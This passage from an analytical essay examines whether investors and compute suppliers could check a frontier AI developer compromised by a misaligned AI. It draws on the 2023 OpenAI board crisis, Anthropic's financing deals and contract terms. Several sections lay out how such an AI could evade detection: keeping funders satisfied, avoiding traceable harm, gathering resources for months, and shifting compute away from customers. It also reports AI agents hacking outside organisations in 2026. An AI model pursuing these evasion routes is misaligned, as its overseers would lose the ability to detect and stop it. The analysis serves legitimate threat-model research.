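These figures also leave out what the other assets would gain if AI development went well. A fund that owns the whole stock market owns a lot of Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell chips and computing to AI companies. If the fund helped slow an AI company down, its other holdings would lose value almost immediately, while the benefit would be avoiding a disaster that might never have happened anyway. Some diversified owners could reasonably want AI development to go faster.

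Index funds are less able to refuse to invest, because they buy whatever is in the index. But they can vote, and shareholders have used their votes to ask for more information about AI. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the US federation of labor unions, asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they use AI and what ethical guidelines they follow. The proposals won about 37% of the votes at Apple and about 43% at Netflix. That is high for proposals that management opposes, which suggests that many large shareholders will back requests for disclosure.

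Support was lower at Alphabet and Meta, which both train frontier models. In 2024, the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked each company for a report on misinformation made with generative AI, and each proposal won less than a fifth of the votes. The founders of both companies hold most of the voting power, so these totals understate support among outside shareholders. None of the four proposals included a request to slow research or to check whether a company's AI systems were misaligned.

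### Why a share price cannot warn of extinction

Stock prices often fall when traders expect trouble. Traders can profit by betting on a bankruptcy they foresee, but not by betting on human extinction.

Suppose a share costs $100. If humanity survives the year, the share will be worth $120, while $100 in a bank account will have grown to $105. If everyone dies, neither is worth anything to anybody. When the chance of extinction is p, the average payoffs are:

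Share: (1 − p) × $120

Bank account: (1 − p) × $105

The share is the better choice whether p is 1% or 50%, because extinction wipes out both alternatives. thezvi makes the same point in passing when comparing Anthropic's stock with its bonds, saying that the two perform identically if the company kills everyone.

Betting against the company is no better. A trader can borrow a share, sell it for $100 and promise to buy it back in a year. If humanity survives, the trader buys it back for $120 and loses $15 after earning $5 in interest on the $100. If humanity doesn't survive, the trader was right but won't be alive to collect the profit.

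A price can still fall because people are afraid. Anyone who thinks other investors will panic next month can make money by selling today. People who expected the world to end might also save less and spend more, which would push down the price of most assets, not just the responsible company's shares. Traders can profit by foreseeing alarm, a lawsuit or a survivable accident, so a falling price might give some warning if the danger became obvious early enough.

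The argument about diversified owners has the same problem. Their other assets give them a reason to prevent a disaster that financial markets would survive, but in an extinction they would lose those assets whatever they had bought. Investors also have their own lives and families to lose, which may be the best reason to expect some of them to refuse funding. That reason is weaker if they believe somebody else will fund the company anyway.

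### Paying for growth

Microsoft's early dealings with OpenAI show how the prospect of more money can change a company's priorities. In 2022, the most-cited goal inside OpenAI was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, who then ran its partnerships and applied AI. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, needed OpenAI to reach it to justify their next investment, of as much as $10 billion. GeekWire reports that OpenAI expanded its sales effort and built up its business for corporate customers.

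ChatGPT came out that November. In January 2023, Altman asked Nadella when he would like OpenAI to start charging for it, and Nadella answered that sooner was best. OpenAI had its own reasons to hurry, since it was short of computing capacity and had turned away 50 million people. Still, a company that had begun as a nonprofit research lab was now asking its largest investor when to start charging for a product.

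Expectations have risen a great deal since then. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi calls "not good growth", and traders on prediction markets lowered their estimate of the company's value by about 4%. A misaligned AI that wanted investors to keep funding the company could therefore simply improve the products and speed up research, as an aligned AI would, and investors would reward it for both.

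### OpenAI in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and both lost their seats. Investors had no seats on the board. Five days later, Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had fired him had left the board.

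The directors had relied partly on a report that Sutskever, who was one of them, had prepared at the others' request. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe artificial general intelligence, according to Piedmont Exedra. Events then moved quickly:

- **Friday.** Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.
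- **Saturday.** Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could take in Altman and his colleagues.
- **Sunday.** The board appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman.
- **Monday.** Nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back.
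- **Tuesday.** Altman discussed possible new directors with Microsoft's executives by text message. That night OpenAI announced his return.

Microsoft could put pressure on the board in several ways. During the crisis, Albergotti (2023) reported in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment* that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of the $10 billion it had promised that year, and that much of the rest was due in tranches of cloud computing. Fortune (2023) noted that it was unclear whether OpenAI could stay in business without Microsoft's cash. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology, so it could keep running the existing models if the partnership collapsed.

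Microsoft's offer of jobs may have mattered even more, because it gave employees who threatened to leave somewhere to go. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and the stock they were still waiting to receive would cost about $25 billion. Nadella testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining a competitor.

The venture capital firms had weaker rights. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reports that most had bought their stakes on terms that gave them a share of profits but no control. Some considered suing the board. Thrive Capital had more immediate leverage because it was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. It told the company that Altman's departure would affect its actions, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Investors Press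 Company's Board To Bring Back Sam Altman As CEO*. Employees therefore stood to lose a chance to sell their stock if he stayed away.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* reported that Microsoft was open to Altman's return if the directors resigned and OpenAI changed its governance so that nothing like his firing could happen again. Microsoft largely got the resignations it wanted. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, but Adam D'Angelo stayed.

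Nadella and Scott also commented on candidates to replace OpenAI's directors. Nadella objected to two because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to GeekWire's report of his testimony. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of his own suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem. He also said that the board could have ignored him and that Altman had started the discussion. Musk's lawyers chose these messages to support their case, so they probably show Microsoft's influence at its greatest.

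It would be unfair to say that investors knowingly overruled a decision about safety. Nadella said that nobody on the board gave him a specific reason for the firing, and OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that it was not a response to the company's safety practices. Investors were also only one source of pressure. Sutskever testified that he changed his mind because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and the threat of losing almost the entire staff was enough to justify that fear.

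The episode still gives reason to doubt that investors would support a board against a compromised developer. Directors who suspected that an AI system was deceiving them might have little proof and be unable to explain themselves in public. Investors could see them much as they saw the board in 2023, as a few directors wrecking a successful company for no clear reason. Back then, investors began pressing for a reversal within days, before they knew why the board had acted.

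Microsoft did later hold back money. Altman had asked Nadella that fall for billions of dollars more. Nadella at first seemed open but changed his mind after the board fired Altman, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder summarizes. So an investor did withhold capital over how a frontier AI company governed itself, but what alarmed it was the board removing the chief executive. OpenAI then looked elsewhere for money and computing, and had found both by 2026.

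Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" could not be relied on to serve the public without regulation, and they worried about how profit incentives shape AI companies, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024).

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Investors were more divided in early 2026, when Anthropic fell out with the US Department of Defense. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on prohibiting their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Talks failed on February 27, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which could stop military contractors from using its products. By then, Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors, half of it that month,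 according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026).

Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) gives the fullest account of what investors wanted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and talked to other investors about possible solutions. Investors whom Reuters doesn't name approached their contacts in the Trump administration. They wanted to prevent a ban on Pentagon contractors using Anthropic's products, and they told the company that they supported it but hoped for a settlement. Some complained that Amodei had antagonized officials when he should have built relationships with them.

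Asking Anthropic to settle is different from asking it to give up its restrictions, and Reuters doesn't report that any investor asked for the latter. Some investors thought Amodei would alienate employees and customers if he appeared to give in. Others were less supportive. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Investors' silence is harder to interpret, because one investor said Anthropic had asked it to say nothing.

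Mathews (2026) interviewed six investors for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* and found no common view. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but said the United States had to be realistic about adversaries with fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Anthropic had done the right thing even if it lost money as a result.

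Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the Pentagon went ahead with the label. Investors supplied another $65 billion in May. The dispute is much weaker evidence than the events at OpenAI that investors push companies forward. Investors wanted it to end because it threatened sales, but they did not make Anthropic choose between its policy and their money. Anthropic's stance was also winning it customers, so safety and revenue were not clearly opposed.

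Who the investors are may make some difference. Mathews notes that many of Anthropic's early backers have ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Investors like these might refuse to fund a dangerous project even if it looked profitable. But that round raised $124 million, less than 0.1% of what Anthropic had raised by mid-2026. As a company grows, it needs money from investors who did not choose it for its views on safety, and the largest of them have the most influence.

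### After the agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, investors had more reason than ever to worry about misaligned AI. AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had hacked outside organizations, including the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked. OpenAI paused some of its training. If investors were inclined to make their funding conditional on safety, this was an obvious time to do it.

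No investor is publicly reported to have made safety a condition of its funding, delayed a payment until a company fixed a safety problem, or withdrawn because of the incidents. The terms of these deals are mostly confidential, so investors may have raised safety privately. Some did reduce their commitments to OpenAI's autumn round, but *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) links this to a fall in AI stocks.

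Meanwhile, other investors were still negotiating to put money into OpenAI. Bloomberg reported that funds from the United Arab Emirates might invest up to $10 billion, and Asianet Newsable reported that the venture capital firms Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz were considering investments too. The Bloomberg report came out on the same day that the foundation behind Wikipedia said it had found what it believed were "rogue" OpenAI agents editing its pages without permission.

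Anthropic's listing in November attracted even more interest. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but charged $83, and that the shares ended their first day 17% higher. The investment firm Altimeter Capital asked for $5 billion of stock, the largest request in its 20-year history. Altimeter had recently cut its investments in AI infrastructure, so it was being selective about where in AI it expected to make money.

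Amodei promised at the listing that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". The founders hold a majority of the votes, which makes this promise more believable than it would be at an ordinary company. But thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever its competitors do, but will slow its work only if the rest of the industry does the same.

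The incidents had some financial consequences. Altman postponed OpenAI's listing after the Hugging Face attack, and California sued the company over the attack in November. Technology stocks also fell after that month's midterm elections because investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry, WGCU reports. Investors evidently respond to safety problems when they expect those problems to lead to laws or lawsuits that cost them money. But someone outside the company has to notice the harm and trace it to the company's AI first, and a misaligned system trying to keep its funding would have a strong reason to avoid causing harm that outsiders could trace to it.

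## The case that power lies with investors who supply the computing

A pension fund that loses confidence in an AI company can only withhold its money, which reduces the compute the company can buy the next year. Amazon could do more, because Anthropic trains and runs its models partly in Amazon's data centers, and Amazon could in principle cut off its access. Even AI systems directing a compromised developer have to run on somebody's computers, and a supplier that suspends service stops the copies on its machines that day.

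On this view, power over a frontier AI company lies with the few investors who also supply its compute. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) supports this view on commercial grounds, reporting that the suppliers have persuaded Anthropic to pay for years of capacity, much of it whether or not Anthropic uses it. But a supplier that is sure of its payments may not want to cut off the company's compute.

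### How a compute-for-equity deal works

The deals differ in detail, but most follow the same steps:

1. A cloud or chip firm agrees to invest in an AI company. It pays in cash, sometimes in tranches, or in credits for its own computing services.
2. The AI company gives the investor shares, or notes that can later turn into shares.
3. The AI company also agrees to buy compute from the investor, usually for several years and often with a minimum payment.
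4. As the AI company pays its computing bills, much of the invested money returns to the investor as revenue.

In November 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. At the same time, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia promised up to $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*.

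Amazon's relationship with Anthropic is older and larger. The current terms date from April 2026, when Amazon invested $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) reports that by October Amazon had invested about $18 billion in all and had promised up to another $15 billion. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* gives $13 billion invested and up to $20 billion to come. Both versions add up to $33 billion, so they probably differ over whether to count one $5 billion payment as already invested.

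Amazon pays each remaining $5 billion tranche once Anthropic reaches a stated level of computing capacity. Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business between May 2026 and April 2036, and it owes Amazon any shortfall. The minimum averages $11 billion a year, a rate at which Anthropic would spend a $5 billion tranche with Amazon in about five and a half months. But Amazon's full $33 billion would cover only 30% of the minimum, so Anthropic has to find the other $77 billion from its customers or from other investors.

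Amazon also keeps its stake. Part of it is notes from 2023 and 2024, with about $6.2 billion outstanding, that can convert into 1.84 billion shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that those shares would be worth about $152.8 billion at the listing price. That is roughly 25 times the outstanding amount of the notes. Amazon has no seat on the board, but it profits from Anthropic's growth as both a seller of computing and an owner.

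Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus in October, including its financing agreements with suppliers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the capacity levels that release Amazon's money and the revenue targets that release Google's. Even without the numbers, it is fairly clear that the suppliers are paying Anthropic to use more compute or earn more revenue, and a compromised developer would willingly do both.

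### Who supplies, owns and competes with whom

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, rent it computing power, sell its models and develop competing ones. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

The three firms also have power over Anthropic because they sell its Claude models. Businesses can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts, and the cloud firm bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Alba and colleagues report that these sales accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. If the three firms stopped selling Claude, Anthropic would lose the sales channel that brings in nearly half its revenue, although some customers would presumably buy from it directly.

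Nvidia has less control over computers already running. It mostly sells its chips to other firms, which install them and rent them out. It could refuse to sell more, but those firms control the chips they already have.

By contrast, SpaceX owns and runs data centers that Anthropic uses but has no reported stake in the company. Its AI business, SpaceXAI, develops the competing Grok models. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI into 2029. Hindustan Times reports that the bill should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026.

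Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips (called TPUs), leases equipment containing them to Anthropic for about $161.2 billion in rent. It has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of that rent in notes instead of cash. Rijo found that Anthropic can never draw the money as cash, and that the notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on November 20, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

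Google's purchase of stock that day slightly weakened its power as a funder. Google had promised Anthropic up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions. Zinner explains that it paid about $10 billion for the stock and that its remaining promise fell to $10 billion. Google can no longer withhold the half it has already paid.

OpenAI's terms are harder to establish because its listing has been postponed and it has not published a prospectus like Anthropic's. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI expected to spend around $45 billion on servers that year, most of it with Microsoft.

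The table combines these deals with the investments described earlier. The contract amounts for Anthropic come mostly from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the November stock purchases from Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*.

| AI company | Other firm | Money invested or promised | Computing supplied | Other roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
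| OpenAI | Microsoft | More than $13bn by late 2025 | Most of OpenAI's server spending in 2026 | Sells OpenAI's models; competitor; invests in Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $50bn promised, $35bn of it conditional | OpenAI raised its commitment by $100bn in 2026 | Competitor; invests in Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | Joined the March 2026 round | Agreement in 2025 covering 10 gigawatts | Sells chips to OpenAI's competitors |
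| OpenAI | SoftBank | Up to $40bn agreed in 2025; $30bn more in 2026 | Shares the cost of the Stargate data centers | – |
| Anthropic | Amazon | About $18bn; up to $15bn more | At least $110bn to April 2036 | Sells Claude; competitor |
| Anthropic | Google | About $33bn; up to $10bn more | At least $114.5bn to July 2033 | Sells Claude; competitor |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Up to $5bn promised in 2025; $1bn in November 2026 | At least $44.9bn to May 2033 | Sells Claude; competitor; part-owner of OpenAI |
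| Anthropic | Nvidia | Up to $10bn promised in 2025; $10bn in November 2026 | Chips that Anthropic rents through other firms | Invests in OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Broadcom | $1bn in November 2026; up to $42bn in notes | About $161.2bn in equipment leases | Guarantees some of the debt behind Anthropic's chips |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | No reported stake | Up to $120.5bn into 2029 | Competitor |

### Circular financing

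Seven of Anthropic's suppliers bought $26 billion of its stock alongside the November listing. Critics call such deals circular financing, because the suppliers' money can come back to them as payment for chips and cloud services. They worry that this makes demand for AI computing look stronger than it is. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) compares that year's deals, several of them OpenAI's, with the way technology firms depended on one another before the dot-com crash. It also quotes a JPMorgan strategist who thought AI companies had stronger finances and clearer ways to make money than their predecessors.

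The suppliers' $26 billion looks smaller next to Anthropic's expected computing bills. Google had already promised its $10 billion share, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*, so only $16 billion was new. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. The full $26 billion would cover about three months of that. Suppliers can help a company grow faster by investing money that it then spends on their computing, but they can't sustain it that way for long.

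Circular financing makes suppliers easier to persuade to invest than other investors. Suppose a cloud firm invests $5 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on computing that costs the cloud firm $3 billion to provide. If the stock becomes worthless, the cloud firm has lost $3 billion, while a pension fund that bought the same amount of stock would have lost $5 billion. The cloud firm can therefore justify investing on weaker evidence that the company is sound.

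Suppliers also make it easier for the company to borrow from others. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy TPUs for Anthropic. A company created for this purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic, whose payments help repay the debt. Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt. Most of that pays 5.75% interest, while the unsupported part pays 8.5%, partly because the unsupported lenders are repaid last.

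Google gives similar support to the companies building data centers for Anthropic, and those companies have borrowed another $15.2 billion. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of financing is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute soon. Much of the lending depends on the financial strength of Broadcom and Google, so a lender with doubts about Anthropic might lend anyway. That weakens the check from purely financial investors and leaves more of the funding decision to the suppliers.

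If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the equipment lease or have the equipment sold. This gives Broadcom power over machines already in use, but only if Anthropic stops paying. A compromised developer with enough money would keep paying its rent, so Broadcom could not use this power against it.

### When a supplier can cut off service

SpaceX, which supplies Anthropic, has the clearest known right to withdraw compute. Either company could end their original May 2026 agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). That agreement was worth nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026), and the companies have since expanded it to as much as $120.5 billion. Under the current terms, neither can use the 90-day exit until initial periods end in January and March 2027, so SpaceX could not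 ordinarily withdraw the capacity before about April 2027.

Musk wrote that the short term was "our request, not Anthropic's", Gizmodo reported. He also said SpaceX might take the capacity back if its own supply became "super tight" (Jain, 2026, *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*).

In a post that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes, Musk also claimed that SpaceX has the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm. Fortune (2026) noted that the companies' press release did not mention the condition and that it was unclear whether the contract contained it.

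This comes closer to a safety condition than anything in the known terms of Amazon's or Google's investments. But its wording covers only an AI that has already done something harmful, and a misaligned system might spend months gathering resources first. If the contract doesn't include the condition, Musk could still use the 90-day exit without giving a reason, but a compromised developer would have three months to prepare.

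The other known terms give suppliers less freedom. Neither Broadcom nor Anthropic can cancel the equipment leases unless the other defaults, CNA reports. Anthropic can leave its main contracts with Amazon and Google only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the problem. Tom's Hardware describes an exit for only two suppliers, SpaceXAI and Lambda. Lambda, a smaller cloud firm, can end most of its deal if it can't secure a data center lease in time.

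A supplier may also be able to suspend service without ending the contract. Cloud firms' standard terms commonly allow this when a customer threatens other people's security or breaks the rules on acceptable use. But a customer spending $110 billion negotiates its own contract and could have narrowed those rights. The exhibits that Rijo lists include financing agreements and a chip lease, but no cloud services agreement with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which is where suspension terms would normally be.

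Suppliers' own filings don't fill many of these gaps. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with the filings of companies Anthropic deals with. The two sides named each other in only four of 18 relationships. Anthropic's prospectus did not name the cloud firm Akamai, to which Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion.

Cloud firms have cut off customers before. In January 2021, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice that it would suspend its service over violent posts, and Parler went offline. A supplier can act quickly when it wants to, but Parler was a tiny customer and Amazon did not own part of it.

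### What a supplier would lose

Anthropic and OpenAI account for a large share of the future revenue that cloud firms have promised their shareholders. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported in May 2026 that the two companies made up about half of the $2 trillion order backlog (the value of contracts signed but not yet fulfilled) at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Anthropic alone accounted for more than 40% of Google's backlog, through a commitment of about $200 billion.

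Anthropic later disclosed a minimum commitment to Google of $114.5 billion, which would be about 25% of the same backlog. Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPUs from Google and other providers, so the earlier, higher figure may include some of that spending. Either share is large enough that Google's executives would think hard before suspending service.

They would also have to consider the consequences of being wrong. Anthropic's commitments oblige it to pay, and do not by themselves guarantee that a supplier will never suspend service. But if Amazon cut off Anthropic without good grounds and refused to restore service, Anthropic could claim a serious breach and try to cancel the rest of its $110 billion commitment. Amazon's stake would probably lose value too. A 10% fall from the listing price would take about $15 billion off just the shares Amazon can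 get for its notes. A supplier without a stake would avoid that loss, so investing in a customer may make a supplier less willing to cut it off.

Broadcom also has a strong reason to help Anthropic stay in business. If Anthropic stopped paying for the TPUs in the $34.5 billion financing, Broadcom could owe the lenders as much as $29 billion, even after the equipment had been sold or leased to someone else.

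How much a supplier would lose also depends on who else wants the machines. Anthropic tells investors that demand for compute will probably exceed supply. If so, Amazon could eventually rent its capacity to other customers, although it built its Rainier data centers specifically for Anthropic's models. SpaceX could use its chips to train Grok. Replacing Anthropic would be much harder in a glut, so suppliers would have the most freedom to act while compute was scarce.

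Oracle's experience gives suppliers another reason to keep a big customer healthy. Its stock fell 45% in the months after it announced a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, according to The Decoder. Other factors may have contributed, but a supplier whose shareholders already doubt that a customer can pay would not want to tell them it had cut off that customer's computing.

### Moving the work elsewhere

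Anthropic buys computing from several suppliers. Tom's Hardware puts the total value of Anthropic's named contracts at between $782 billion and $807 billion. Broadcom's leases are about a fifth of that, SpaceXAI's contract about 15%, and Google's and Amazon's minimums about 14% each. These are shares of spending over a decade, so they don't show how much of Anthropic's current work would stop if a supplier withdrew. In April, Anthropic called Amazon its primary provider for training and "mission-critical workloads", which suggests that losing Amazon would hurt Anthropic more than Amazon's 14% share implies.

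Anthropic has software that distributes work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that changing providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. If a provider suddenly suspended service, the disruption would be worse, because Anthropic would have to find room on machines that were probably already busy.

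A compromised developer could make that room by no longer serving customers. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Anthropic treats its compute as a single resource shared among all this work, so if it lost a quarter of its capacity, it could in principle stop serving customers and continue nearly all of its internal deployment. It would lose a great deal of revenue, but an AI close to its goal might accept that.

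Several suppliers acting together could do much more damage. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic, so an agreement among them to cut it off would look like an attempt to destroy a rival. Alba and colleagues report that the companies' ties to Anthropic have already attracted antitrust scrutiny. Their lawyers would probably tell them not to discuss such an agreement without strong public evidence or a government order.

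Anthropic is also reducing its reliance on the cloud firms. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it will lease computing equipment, while other companies provide the buildings, electricity and data-center operations. This is a sensible way to avoid depending on competitors, but it would replace some suppliers who understand AI well with landlords and equipment lessors who may know much less about it. Those firms could still turn off the power, but they would be even less able than the cloud firms to judge when to do so.

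### Whether a supplier would notice

A cloud firm sees how many machines a customer uses, how much electricity they consume and how much data enters and leaves the building. It generally does not examine what customers run on the machines, and customers pay for that privacy. An AI company doing legitimate research and a compromised developer would both use an enormous amount of compute at all hours, and the compromised developer could do so without missing a payment or exceeding its rented capacity.

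Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show how limited a cloud firm's view can be. In September 2025, it cut off some services to a military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft began the review that led to that decision after the article appeared, and said it had not looked at the customer's content. Journalists could find people willing to describe what the unit was doing, but they might have no human source if only an AI system had information about what a company's computers were doing.

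A supplier would be more likely to notice if the AI attacked the supplier's own systems or used its machines to attack someone else. Such an attack could also provide the evidence to justify a suspension. A misaligned AI would therefore have the same reason to behave well with suppliers as with investors, at least until it no longer needed rented computers.

Amazon, Google and SpaceX also employ AI researchers who could ask better questions than most investors. Musk says he spent a lot of time with Anthropic's senior staff before agreeing to lease the company the Colossus 1 data center, and that their efforts to make Claude good for humanity impressed him. But he was judging the company largely by what they told him. If they had been relying on a misaligned AI for their information, they could have answered every question honestly and still misled him.

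## What investors are shown before and after they invest

Musk talked with Anthropic's staff before he agreed to supply the company. Most investors also get documents, and some get continuing access. How much they see depends on how much they invest and what else they do for Anthropic. A fund leading a round can ask for almost anything before it commits, while someone who buys a single share on the Nasdaq gets only what Anthropic publishes.

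The table's entries for venture funds and lenders are based on standard contract terms, because the terms they agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly secret. The entries for suppliers come mainly from competition regulators. "Unknown" means the public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

| Investor | Accounts | Contracts | Technical briefings | Safety incidents | Internal use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
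| Lead venture fund | Annual and quarterly accounts, budget | Usually the main ones, before investing | Usual before investing, but the company can withhold trade secrets | Unknown | Unknown |
| Late participant in a large round | Selected figures; regular accounts only if its stake is big enough | Unknown | Unknown; perhaps a presentation | Unknown beyond public reports | Unknown |
| Supplier that also invests | Revenue and customer data in at least one partnership | Its own; otherwise unknown | Models and training methods in some partnerships, with exchanges of staff in at least one | Unknown, apart from those on its own systems | Mostly unknown; Microsoft had some rights to OpenAI's internal models |
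| Lender | Regular accounts and notice of default | Those that secure the loan | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Public shareholder | Audited annual and unaudited quarterly accounts | Important ones, with redactions | Published material only | Those the company publishes | General descriptions |

The last two columns would matter most to an investor in a compromised developer, and they have the most gaps.

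### Venture funds and late participants

Paul Gompers, Will Gornall, Steven Kaplan and Ilya Strebulaev surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms for *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2020). The average deal took 83 days to close. In that time, the firm spent 118 hours on due diligence, about three weeks' work for one person, and called ten references.

When asked what mattered most in choosing an investment, 47% of the firms named the management team and 37% named something about the business, such as its product or market. Putting the team first makes sense when investing in a young company, which may change its product several times before it finds customers.

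The survey dates from 2015 and 2016 and mostly covers much smaller companies, so a fund investing a billion dollars in Anthropic presumably investigates more thoroughly. But if the fund has the same priorities, it will put much of its effort into deciding whether the founders are able and honest. The founders of a compromised developer could be both, and their former colleagues and customers could sincerely vouch for them without knowing anything about what the AI systems were doing inside the company.

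After investing, a fund relies on its information rights. The National Venture Capital Association, a US trade body, publishes a model agreement that many start-ups adapt. Under it, investors above a chosen size get annual and quarterly accounts and a budget, and can inspect the company's books and question its officers. The company can refuse to share trade secrets and can exclude competitors altogether. At a frontier AI company, the way a model was trained and how it behaved in testing could easily count as trade secrets, so the trade secret exception might cover most of what a worried investor would want to see.

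OpenAI has also limited what it tells investors who back its rivals. In October 2024, during OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round, Reuters reported that the company had asked investors not to fund five competitors, including Anthropic and xAI. According to TechCrunch's report on court documents from Musk's lawsuit, Altman later denied that there was a general ban, but said that investors with access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made "non-passive" investments in competitors.

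This is a normal precaution, since an investor who helps run a rival could pass on secrets. But it also cuts off people who could compare two frontier companies from the inside and notice if one looked strange. Coatue and Sequoia have backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether they lost any access depends on whether their stakes count as passive, and neither company has said.

Investors who join a large round late often see less than the lead fund. The lead has already negotiated the price, and the company may have more offers than it needs, so a small investor might have to decide based on a presentation, a few financial figures and a respected fund's decision to invest. Its stake may also be too small to come with information rights. Some people invest through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that pools several people's money for a single investment. Their contract is with whoever runs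 the vehicle, and they may have no right to information from the AI company.

Anthropic had not published audited accounts when it held its funding round in May 2026. In September, AllMind noted that still no public document contained audited figures for Anthropic's growth and margins. The investors in the May round may have seen such figures privately.

### Cloud firms

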